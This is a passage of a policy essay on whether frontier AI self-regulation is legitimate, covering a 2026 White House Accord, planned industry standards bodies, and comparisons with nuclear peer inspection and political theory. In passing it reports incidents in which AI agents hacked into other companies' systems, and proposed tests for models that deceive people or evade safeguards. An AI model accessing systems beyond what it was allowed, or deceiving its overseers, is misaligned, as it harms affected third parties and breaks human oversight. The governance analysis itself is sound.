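# Legitimacy problems in industry self-regulation of frontier AI: consent, enforcement and who chooses the auditor

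## What frontier AI companies have promised, and what makes a rule legitimate

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 they have made a series of voluntary public commitments about safety, including promises to test models before release, watch for dangerous abilities and let outsiders check some of the work. Under this kind of self-regulation, the same company writes, applies and enforces the rules. Much of the argument about self-regulation concerns whether it works, but another question is whether a company has the right to make these rules, which political theorists call a question of legitimacy. If a frontier model breaks into a hospital's computers, most of the people who suffer will have had no part in writing the rule that failed, and they can reasonably ask what gave the company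 the right to write it.

The most prominent recent promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), which six companies and President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding". The title is slightly misleading because researchers mostly use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more able than any human. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the Accord uses the term for AI in general, following Trump's preference. Kumari adds in *US AI accord* that Trump ordered the federal government on the same day to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law permits. The promise therefore concerns the models these companies train and sell now.

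### The text of the Accord

The Accord fits on one page, and The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, a report from the Indian news agency ANI, quotes most of it. The signatories begin with the premise that each company is responsible for the safety of what it builds and for earning the trust of its customers and the public. This places responsibility on each company separately, for its own models, before any mention of a regulator. The Accord then describes how a company should oversee itself, in four "layers of controls and audits".

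The Accord starts with internal controls. Each company promises to monitor what its models can do and how far their behaviour matches what the developer wants (their "alignment"), both during training and after release. The signatories single out cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also make a more specific promise, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes from the copy on Trump's social network: each company will "ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently disclosed incidents in which their AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) hacked into other companies' systems. This promise comes closest to committing the companies to a result rather than a procedure. It is also the easiest for an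 outsider to check, since the owner of a hacked system may well notice. But because of the words "in unintended ways", whether a company has kept the promise depends on what it intended.

Next, each company must empower an internal team to confirm that the controls work and that somebody fixes the faults. A bank or a drug maker would call this internal audit. Few people would object to it, though the team's members are employees of the company whose controls they check.

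The outside check has drawn the most attention. Each company promises to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". An external auditor checks whether a developer's controls work as claimed, while an evaluator tests the models themselves, for instance by trying to get one to help with a cyberattack. A company could hire either and comply with the letter of the clause, although the assessment of controls it describes is an auditor's job.

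The phrase "as intended" is the weaker part of the clause. If a company designs a feeble filter against questions about pathogens, and the filter works exactly as designed, an auditor who follows the clause literally has nothing to report. The clause does not cover whether the filter was good enough. A financial auditor faces a version of this problem, but compares a company's accounts with accounting standards that the company did not write. The Accord provides no such outside standard.

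Finally, each company must designate an "independent committee of the board of directors" to oversee the teams that run the controls, receive the reports of the internal and external reviewers, and make sure that problems get fixed. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* treats this as a significant step because it moves safety from the technical departments to directors, who can weigh an unwelcome test result against the money to be made from a quick release. That seems right, but a board committee's independence ordinarily means independence from management. Its members still answer for the company's interests, so the committee can protect the company from its executives more easily than it can protect the public.

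The Accord ends with two sentences about the future. In one, the signatories agree to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for safety, so the companies that the auditors check will also write the standards for the check. The other reads, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The signatories do not ask Congress for a law or promise to support one, though they say they will carry out the controls and audits whether or not anyone requires it. National Law Review calls the sentence about codifying possibly the most interesting in the Accord, because it lets a later Congress treat the text as a first draft. A company that wanted to delay legislation could also use that sentence, citing the Accord as evidence that the steps are already under way.

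Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Unlike the other five companies, Nvidia is known mainly for the chips on which they train their models. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* also lists people who attended the White House meeting and did not sign, including Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir. The accord is voluntary and covers only the six companies that signed. The absence of Amazon and Microsoft matters because both build AI models and rent out the computers on which other companies train theirs. No company from outside the United States signed either.

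### What the text leaves out

National Law Review lists many gaps in the Accord. It contains no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and creates no government certificate that a company could gain or lose. It does not define "independent" or specify who may serve as an auditor, what qualifications auditors need, which tests to run or what a report must contain. The government neither selects nor approves the auditors. Companies do not have to publish the results, so the public may have to take a company's word that it passed. The Accord also gives the board committee no instructions for handling a serious finding from an auditor.

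National Law Review calls these omissions understandable in a short voluntary agreement, but also the framework's main weakness. A testing manual would not fit on one page, and the right tests for a frontier model will change within months anyway. But a duty to publish would have taken only one line, as would a ban on auditors who hold shares in the company they audit, or a named official to whom an auditor could take an unresolved finding. It is more likely that the signatories left out the duty to publish because they did not want one or could not agree on one.

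The lack of an enforcer, at least, fits what the administration had already decided. A presidential order on AI and cybersecurity set up a voluntary arrangement for government work with frontier models, and it states that nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (June 2026), takes this disclaimer as confirmation that the administration prefers to work with the industry by agreement. Trump was open about that preference after the September meeting, when he told reporters, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing" (ABP Live, *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*).

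He also said that he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he named no members and did not explain how it would operate. In October the government instead set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026), a Czech news report, Trump gave it the job of coordinating federal efforts to keep America's lead in the technology. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that its charter was adopted in mid-October. Keeping America's lead can conflict with supervising the leading companies, because a regulator sometimes has to slow down the firm that is ahead.

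### The dates of December 2026

The Accord got a timetable on 3 December 2026, when task force members met the six signatories. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, so the board committee that Musk promised will presumably be a committee of the SpaceX board. The White House described the outcome in a statement, and Reuters summarised it in a report that CNA (2026) and The Standard (2026) both ran. The report uses different verbs for different items, and those differences should be preserved.

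| Verb | What the companies will do | By |
|---|---|---|
| "agreed to" | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| "agreed to" | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 |
| "committed to" | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| "will aim to" | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord | 31 January 2027 |

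"Committed to" and "will aim to" are the White House's words, while "agreed to" is the Reuters reporter's. A company that hires no auditor by the end of December will have failed to do what it agreed to do, but one whose board committee has not met by the end of January can still say that it aimed to. "Will aim to" is the weakest of the three phrases, and it applies to the only item that concerns compliance with the Accord as a whole. The reviewer in that item is also part of the company under review.

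The order of the deadlines is also odd, because the companies are to hire auditors by 31 December but the minimum standards for the controls are not due until a month later. Folha de Pernambuco's *Gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* (2026), a Brazilian report on the same statement, adds that the signatories stressed the importance of developing standards for auditing the internal safeguards, which implies that those standards still needed work. For at least the first few weeks, then, auditors will have no agreed standard to judge their clients against. Auditors hired early could help write good standards, but they could then end up assessing work they helped design, a conflict of interest familiar in accounting.

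Folha de Pernambuco also reports that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Google's announcement of the group's founding, *Frontier Model Forum*, limits membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and are willing to contribute to the group's work. These criteria exclude regulators, consumer groups and unions, although the founders promised to collaborate with policymakers, academics and civil society.

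None of this made the Accord legally binding. Semafor still called it a "nonbinding accord" after the meeting, in a passage that opens Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and the Reuters summary mentions no consequence for a missed date. The timetable does have some value. In September a company could have put off hiring an auditor for years without breaking its word, but after December a journalist can point to a missed deadline.

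### Earlier promises

In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including internal and external red-teaming, or deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. The companies intended these commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Researchers have since graded how well each company kept its commitments.

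In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, a larger and more international group of companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which commits each company to set risk thresholds in advance, keep its models below them, and be suitably transparent to outsiders, including governments.

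The companies also have their own safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each describes dangerous abilities a model might develop and the safeguards the company will then apply. Each company can amend its framework whenever it chooses.

The Accord goes further than these earlier commitments in some respects and less far in others. The board committee is new, at least as a shared promise. So is an outside check on the controls themselves, since the 2023 companies had promised only outside attempts to break the models. But the Seoul signatories committed themselves, in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, not to develop models that fail to meet their risk standards. Under the four layers of the Accord, a company must fix problems but does not promise to hold a model back until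 it has. The attitude to regulation has also changed. In 2023 the companies described their promises as a bridge to regulation and specified when they would lapse. Three years later, regulation was something that "may make sense". Amazon and Microsoft, both among the seven companies of 2023, did not sign the Accord.

### Who writes the rule, and who can overrule them

Some terms will help from here on, because people who argue about the Accord often use "self-regulation" and "legitimacy" in more than one sense.

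Self-regulation means that the companies under a rule also write it, apply it and police it. Co-regulation means that a private body writes rules or carries out inspections, but a public body authorises it, supervises it and can override it. British advertising has both. Newspaper and poster advertisements are self-regulated. The Advertising Standards Authority, which the advertising industry funds, handles complaints about them under a code that the industry wrote. Television advertisements are co-regulated. The same organisation handles complaints about them, but it acts for Ofcom, the public communications regulator, which must approve changes to the code and can step in. The complaints procedure is much the same in both cases, but the difference matters when the industry and the public want different things, because for television someone outside the industry makes the final decision.

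The Accord is, for now, self-regulation. It fails the test for co-regulation because no official approves the standards that the companies write, and no official can reject an auditor or order a company to run a test again. A president signed the Accord, the White House hosted the meetings, and a government statement gave the December dates, but public officials have so far acted as host and witness. The task force could become a supervisor if the December meeting becomes regular and someone gives the task force powers.

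### What legitimacy means

"Legitimate" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A rule-maker has normative legitimacy if it has the right to make rules for others, whether or not they accept it. It has sociological legitimacy if people believe it has that right. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), an essay by Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane about bodies such as the World Trade Organization, makes roughly this distinction.

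A man who directs traffic in a stolen police uniform has sociological legitimacy as long as drivers believe he is an officer, but he has no normative legitimacy. A real officer in plain clothes whom every driver ignores has normative legitimacy but no sociological legitimacy. An opinion poll can measure whether drivers believe someone is a police officer, but it can't establish whether he is one.

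By its own account, the Accord is meant mostly to build confidence. The signatories say its four layers will give customers, the public and the companies themselves "confidence that the technology is operating as intended", and Zuckerberg wrote afterwards that the commitments "should give people more confidence". Confidence that a model works is different from a belief that its maker has the right to set the rules, though the first probably encourages the second. It is reasonable to want public confidence, because an institution that nobody believes in will struggle to do its job. But a promise to produce confidence does not show that the public should feel it, or that the companies have the right to make these rules.

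The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf described two sources of such a right, most fully in *Governing in Europe* (1999), a book about the European Union. Input legitimacy comes from the participation or authorisation of the people whom a rule affects, which Scharpf linked to Abraham Lincoln's "government by the people". Output legitimacy comes from good results for those same people, or "government for the people". The EU interested him because its institutions made decisions at some distance from any voter and had to justify much of what they did by the results.

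If a town's residents elect its water board and can vote it out, the board has input legitimacy, even if it is incompetent. A private firm that delivers clean, cheap water for decades has a claim to output legitimacy, even though nobody elected it and it may answer to no one in the town. Most people want both kinds of legitimacy, but an institution can have one without the other.

On the input side, the Accord has only one elected signatory, Trump, and a defender can fairly say that his election by American voters gives the document some public authorisation. That authorisation is limited because he did not sign a law, no legislature voted on the text, and many of the people who would live with the consequences of a failure do not vote in American elections.

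On the output side the companies have a more natural case, since they can say that their controls prevent harm, but this is hard to show. The water firm's customers can check its results at the tap every day. A frontier developer guards against events that are rare and possibly very large, so a company with poor controls can keep a clean record for years through luck alone. Outsiders would need to see the audits to tell luck from competence, and the companies have no duty to publish them. The lack of a publication clause therefore weakens this kind of promise more than it would in most industries, because it removes the main evidence for a claim to good results.

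The gap in the definition of "independent" causes a similar problem. An outside audit can make a company more credible, but only if the auditor has credibility apart from the company. The missing penalty is a harder case. Some people think that a promise without a penalty is not a rule, while others think that reputation, customers and the threat of legislation serve the same purpose as a fine. Definitions will not settle that dispute, because it depends partly on evidence about how companies have behaved.

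### Three positions

Defenders of self-regulation argue that frontier developers should write and police their own rules because they understand the technology best and can change a rule as quickly as the models change. In their view, developers should do this through promises like the Accord and through the industry standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

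Defenders of public authority hold that only a legislature, or an agency that answers to one, has the right to set these rules. They argue that the people at risk never authorised the companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, and that a company cannot credibly punish itself.

Defenders of private oversight under a public supervisor think private specialists should do the technical testing and inspection. A public body would set the minimum requirements, decide who may act as an inspector and keep the power to overrule inspectors. National Law Review sketches a similar arrangement as a possible successor to the Accord.

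## The case for letting developers regulate themselves

People who defend self-regulation disagree about how much they want. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia think each company can look after its own products without a new regulator or an industry-wide agreement. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint standards body, SAFA, though they originally wanted one under federal oversight. President Trump got companies from both camps to sign the Accord and compared it to "a constitution", as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The two camps share several arguments, some of which are good.

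### Knowledge, speed and self-interest

The best argument for letting a developer regulate itself is that it knows the most about its models. Its staff watched them train and can test versions that nobody outside has seen. The federal government has few people who could do the same. The director of its main testing office, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), resigned in July 2026 after about three months (Kahn, *A FINRA for AI?*, 2026). Industry insiders also doubt that CAISI has the expertise and money to examine the newest models (ETV Bharat, *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027*, 2026). The insiders have an interest in thinking so, and Congress could fix a shortage of money by increasing CAISI's funding. But officials would probably write a worse rule today without the developers' help.

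Private standards can also change faster than statutes. Demis Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay of 14 July 2026, suggested that a standards body should revise its tests "perhaps quarterly to start". Few legislatures revise anything quarterly. The government's own record that summer helps his case. In June the administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company then negotiated for two and a half weeks with no established procedure, as Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) recounts. A defender of self-regulation can say that public authority looks like this when nobody has written technical standards in advance. (The episode also proves that the government can move in a day when it wants to.)

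Another argument is that self-interest gives companies a reason to make their models safe. In a post on 15 September, Zuckerberg wrote that "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them", so the market rewards companies whose models do what users ask. He added that companies face "significant liability" for harm. *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach on an AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes his conclusion that every lab has "the ability to take its own actions" to train safely. As evidence, he said that Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security, without asking rivals to do the same. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Huang made a similar case the same day. He said that a company should pause if it finds a product unsafe, and that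 companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can".

Zuckerberg accepts outside checks but objects to coordination. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he called independent evaluators "industry best practice" and asked for a "larger and more diverse ecosystem" of them. He thinks a company should hire evaluators because it is wise to do so.

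The market incentives in this argument protect customers much better than they protect anyone else. An agent that helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, as he asked, is perfectly aligned with its user. Liability does cover harm to outsiders, but courts and legislatures create liability, so this part of the case for self-regulation depends on public authority. Liability also tends to come late. Weeks before Zuckerberg's post, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle state lawsuits alleging that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children, though it admitted no wrongdoing (Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*). And because a company can lose no more than everything it owns, even the threat of bankruptcy won't make it careful enough about harms larger than that.

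The Muse delay is evidence that a company will sometimes wait without being ordered to, although it is a single case and the account comes from Meta itself. Hassabis is less confident that companies will keep doing so. He wrote that the field is "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race", in which capabilities outpace understanding. If he is right, a company that wants to slow down may fear that a rival will use the time to get ahead. That fear is a reason to have a common standard, which Zuckerberg's version of self-regulation cannot provide.

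Finally, defenders point to the lack of a law. Congress moved slowly before the November midterm elections and the White House did not press for new rules, according to 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Defenders argue that a voluntary audit this winter is better than waiting for a law that may never pass. Voluntary audits may also lead to compulsory ones, since legislators can copy a standard that engineers have already tried, as American states did a century ago with the steam-boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a modest version of this argument when he signed the Accord, telling reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, a Trump adviser, sounded more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

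I would give this last argument a good deal of weight if the companies had merely been waiting for Congress.

李, citing The Information's unnamed sources, reports that the White House had drafted an order for a public-private AI regulator and that it stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it. Because they opposed the order, neither man can fairly cite the absence of a public rule as a reason to trust the industry's own rules.

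### The body that Hassabis asked for

Hassabis ran Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, when he published his essay. He stepped down in August and is now its chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). He asked for a system that would give public authorities more power than the Accord does, although people often cite him as a champion of self-regulation.

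He wanted the United States to set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under a federal agency. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold would count as "Frontier-class". At first, developers would volunteer such models for review up to 30 days before release. The reviewers would test for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. In time the body would write tests that developers could not see beforehand, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

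Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. This requirement would cover foreign models and open models, which others can download and run. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body to have a board with an independent majority, answer to the US government and, ideally, start work before the end of the year.

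So he disagrees with Zuckerberg on whether developers need a common judge, and with the Accord on whether that judge needs state backing. His finished scheme would be co-regulation, with only the opening stage voluntary. The essay gives no date for ending that stage and doesn't say who would decide that the tests work. If the developers decide, they can stay in the voluntary stage as long as they like. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, accepted the pragmatic case for starting this way but asked for "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system.

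Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the proposal, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it "thoughtful". Sacks, who usually opposes anything like a licence, thought it better than direct government regulation of frontier AI. Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees FINRA, would have overseen the AI body too.

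### How the plan became SAFA

The government part of the plan then failed because the draft order did not win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). This explanation fits 李's account of lobbying from outside. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that it would not get involved until the industry reached a consensus. In mid-September OpenAI confirmed that the three were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they would go ahead "without government oversight" and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

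According to 李, SAFA's planners want it to support outside testing of models before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, specify what each developer must do to keep its existing voluntary promises, and set qualifications for auditors and auditing firms. The last two tasks would fill gaps in the Accord, but the standards would come from a body that the audited companies founded. The head of the Canadian developer Cohere has already accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel".

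| | Hassabis's proposal (July) | SAFA (reports from September) |
|---|---|---|
| Public supervisor | The US government | None |
| Testing | The body tests models, with federal agencies in sensitive areas | Support for outside testers; the planners have not decided whether SAFA will test models too |
| If a model fails | Eventually, no deployment in the US market | Undecided |
| Who must take part | Every developer above the threshold | Undecided; Meta and many open-model developers will probably miss the first round |

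The planners have not settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work, and some want to add tests to those CAISI already runs. Possible chief executives include Sriram Krishnan, a former Trump adviser on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Biden. Paul Christiano, a candidate for scientific adviser, both advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. He knows the subject as well as almost anyone, but his two roles show how hard it will be to find experts with no tie to the companies or the government. Infobae (2026) notes that SAFA still has no legal statute or defined means of enforcement.

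SAFA does not appear to have launched by early December 2026. The Accord's signatories agreed a timetable that month under which they coordinate through the older Frontier Model Forum, and three of the six (Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) are not among SAFA's founders. Even the founders do not always make the same commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Google, signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, an international declaration that commits them to some independent testing and to shutting down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

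SAFA's founders also keep asking for legislation. Amodei wants an agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models, and Anthropic has published a legislative proposal on testing. OpenAI's head of global affairs has called on the government to create formal standards and a regulator. SAFA looks like their second choice, which they can start now. Some of the work may need the government anyway. Amodei has asked for antitrust permission so that rivals can agree to slow down, but the chair of the Federal Trade Commission has said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek such exemptions.

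### Raz and the service conception of authority

Suppose SAFA begins operating and tells a developer to delay a model. Why should the developer obey, if nobody elected SAFA? The answer that best suits self-regulation comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). His "service conception" holds that an authority's job is to serve the people it directs by helping them act on reasons they already have.

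A skier who hires a mountain guide already has a reason to avoid avalanches, and the guide's orders should rest on that reason and others like it (Raz's "dependence thesis"). The guide has authority if the skier will avoid avalanches more reliably by following her orders than by judging the snow himself. Raz called this the "normal justification thesis", and it is the main part of his account. His "pre-emption thesis" adds that the order replaces the skier's own judgment of the slope. If the skier obeys only when the slope also looks dangerous to him, he is still relying on his own less reliable judgment and gains nothing from the guide.

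A private body can pass this test of legitimacy, because the test doesn't require an election, a statute or a public office. Developers have strong reasons to avoid a disaster, but competition also gives them a motive to read ambiguous evaluation results generously. A standards body that sees results from several companies and has no product to ship could well judge better than any one of them. Its members would then have good reason to obey it even when they disagreed.

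The Accord does badly on the same test because each company sets its own minimum standards and can presumably change them. SAFA could do better, but only if its members accept rulings they think are wrong.

A harder problem is that Raz's test concerns the people who receive the orders. A ski guide may have legitimate authority over the skiers, but villagers at the foot of the slope may still ask who allowed anyone to ski above their houses. SAFA's subjects would be the developers, while much of the danger from a failed model falls on people who have nothing to do with them.

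Raz can partly reply that the reasons that count in his test include moral reasons as well as selfish ones. The skiers have a moral reason not to bury the village, so a guide who helps them act on it serves the villagers too. This seems right for questions of fact, such as whether the slope will slide, but it is much less convincing for how much danger the village should accept so that other people can ski. In a later essay, "The Problem of Authority" (2006), Raz limited his test to matters where getting the answer right is more important than deciding for oneself. A village could reasonably say that its own exposure to avalanches is not one of those matters.

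This suggests fairly strong authority for SAFA over how to test a model, but much weaker authority over what level of danger is acceptable. Hassabis draws a similar line in his essay, writing that questions about values and new economic models "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone". A pass mark, however, involves both testing and a judgement about acceptable danger. Measuring how much a model helps a novice make a pathogen is a technical job, but deciding how much help is too much means deciding what risk everyone else will bear.

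Raz's argument also gives no reason to prefer private bodies. If a well-staffed public agency would guide developers better than SAFA, the agency is preferable under his test. The choice between them depends on how such bodies perform in practice.

### The nuclear operators who inspected each other

American nuclear operators cannot license their own plants, but they have graded each other since the early 1980s, and this arrangement is probably the best precedent that SAFA has. Ro Khanna (2026), the Democratic congressman who represents part of Silicon Valley, was therefore only half right about nuclear power when he attacked the Accord on the grounds that America does not let airlines certify their own planes and grade each other, or let nuclear operators do the same.

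After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, a presidential commission urged the nuclear industry to set and police higher standards for itself. Before the end of the year, the electricity companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The title of political scientist Joseph Rees's book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes the companies' position after the accident. The public did not distinguish carefully between operators, so a disaster at the worst plant could force even the best ones to close.

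INPO sent teams to each plant that included experienced staff from other companies. They watched operators work, reviewed records, interviewed people, and gave the managers a list of faults to correct. INPO also gave each plant an overall rating, which it kept from the public. At an annual meeting, its president showed the assembled chief executives the rating of every plant. An executive with a poor rating had to sit among colleagues who knew that his plant endangered theirs. Rees thought this peer pressure explained much of INPO's influence. INPO also had financial influence because the industry's mutual insurer took its judgments into account.

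The hardest test came at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania nuclear plant owned by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO's inspectors criticised the plant repeatedly during the 1980s, but the company did not fix the problems. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, ordered Peach Bottom to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. INPO's president, Zack Pate, then sent the company's leaders a scathing assessment that blamed senior management, and the top executives left soon afterwards. The plant restarted in 1989.

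Peach Bottom was only partly the success for peer pressure that it is often said to be. INPO targeted the company's leaders, whom a regulator checking compliance with technical rules might have left alone. But years of private criticism and bad ratings had failed before the NRC closed the plant, and the company could not ignore an order that stopped it selling electricity from its reactors.

INPO relied on the NRC at other times too. The NRC wrote the binding minimum rules, kept its own inspectors at the plants and could shut a reactor without the industry's consent. INPO could therefore concentrate on raising operators above the minimum, and a company that resisted INPO knew that the NRC might step in. American plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns by the 1990s than at the time of Three Mile Island, but the NRC had tightened its own rules over the same years, so nobody can cleanly separate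 INPO's effect from the NRC's.

Some of INPO's advantages would be hard for AI developers to copy. In the 1980s most American electricity companies were local monopolies, so an operator could teach a neighbour its safety methods without losing customers. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. INPO also had dozens of members, and a rating from dozens of peers is harder to dismiss as a rival's trick than a rating from two. What happens to one AI company does affect the others to some extent, as they found when the summer's hacking incidents alarmed people about the whole industry. Amodei said in September that after a rival's accident a company should "look at our own record" rather than attack the rival, which is roughly the attitude INPO tried to teach.

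The largest difference is that frontier AI has no equivalent of the NRC. CAISI can test models but does not license them, and the administration has said its order on AI and cybersecurity involves no mandatory licensing. The closest American equivalent to the Peach Bottom shutdown is the export-control order that froze Anthropic's models in June, and the officials who issued it had no agreed standard for deciding when to lift it. INPO's history supports something close to Hassabis's July proposal, with industry experts inspecting companies and a public body able to stop a company that ignores them. It gives much less support to SAFA in its September form.

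## The case that only public authority can set these rules

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut Peach Bottom because Congress had given it power over reactors, but no legislature has given frontier developers power over the people their models might harm. Defenders of public authority argue that good engineering cannot make up for this, and part of their case would hold even if all six signatories complied fully with the Accord.

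### Power over strangers

In November 2026 Dario Amodei told Anderson Cooper of CBS News that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few people making these decisions. Cooper asked who had elected Amodei and Sam Altman. "No one, no one, honestly no one," Amodei replied, in an exchange that Townhall's *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026) reprints.

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit offers a reason for discomfort that applies even if Amodei decides everything well. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit describes a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave may live as comfortably as a free man, but only while the master's mood lasts, and he has to keep the master happy. Pettit says the master still dominates him, because the master could interfere at will and nothing forces him to consider the slave's interests. Even a kinder master would dominate the slave unless the slave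 were free of the master's power or had some control over it.

A developer that decides how firmly a model must refuse to help with cyberattacks also partly decides how much risk hospital patients face. Even if it chooses carefully and publishes a promise, it can choose differently next year, and the patients can't stop it. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) opens with Altman's remark to Politico in October that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Altman may be right about the trade-off, since most people accept some road deaths in return for cars, but Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make it for everyone else.

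Defenders of public authority need to claim only that the government should set and enforce safety standards, even if companies test their own products. The Business Times' *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally*, an essay by a former Unesco official, asserts that no other sector lets companies assess their own products and decide whether they are safe to release. This is an exaggeration, because American car makers certify their own vehicles. But they certify them against standards that the government wrote, and the government can order a recall.

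Pettit's account is difficult to use here because he counts as interference only what someone does more or less intentionally, so a careless driver does not dominate the pedestrian he hits. If a model unexpectedly breaks into a hospital, its developer has not interfered with the patients in Pettit's sense. A defender of the argument can answer that releasing the model despite a known risk was deliberate, even though the break-in was an accident. This answer works for dangers that the developer measured and accepted, but less well for dangers that surprised everybody.

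The Townhall columnist's argument that the market already controls developers, like Zuckerberg's version, leaves out people who never bought the model. The columnist also praises the American founders for filtering democracy through representatives. That is a fair argument against a referendum on every invention, but it hardly counts against rules made by Congress, since the founders designed Congress to do that filtering.

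Governments can dominate people too. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes Amodei telling CBS in September that a single government "could abuse this technology just as easily as a single company could". Pettit would agree, since he holds that state power also dominates people unless they can control and contest it.

The White House's conduct this autumn shows why the worry is serious. According to Austin, Trump threatened frontier developers with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow down. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), attended the signing of the Accord and revealed the next morning that his agency was investigating several signatories. Days later he joined the task force that manages the government's relations with them. The companies had to guess what would please the administration, much as Pettit's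 slave must guess what will please his master.

Austin wants AI governance to be, at a minimum, representative, transparent and accountable. That standard is an objection to an official's private discretion as much as to a company's. A statute meets it better, because elected legislators pass it in public, courts can hold officials to its terms and a later Congress can repeal it. So the domination argument supports law rather than government control in general. American law does not fully answer the argument, however, since a patient in Nairobi has no more control over Congress than over Anthropic. Amodei has suggested joint oversight by a group of elected governments, though he expects that to be "the work of years".

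### Promises that keep a law away

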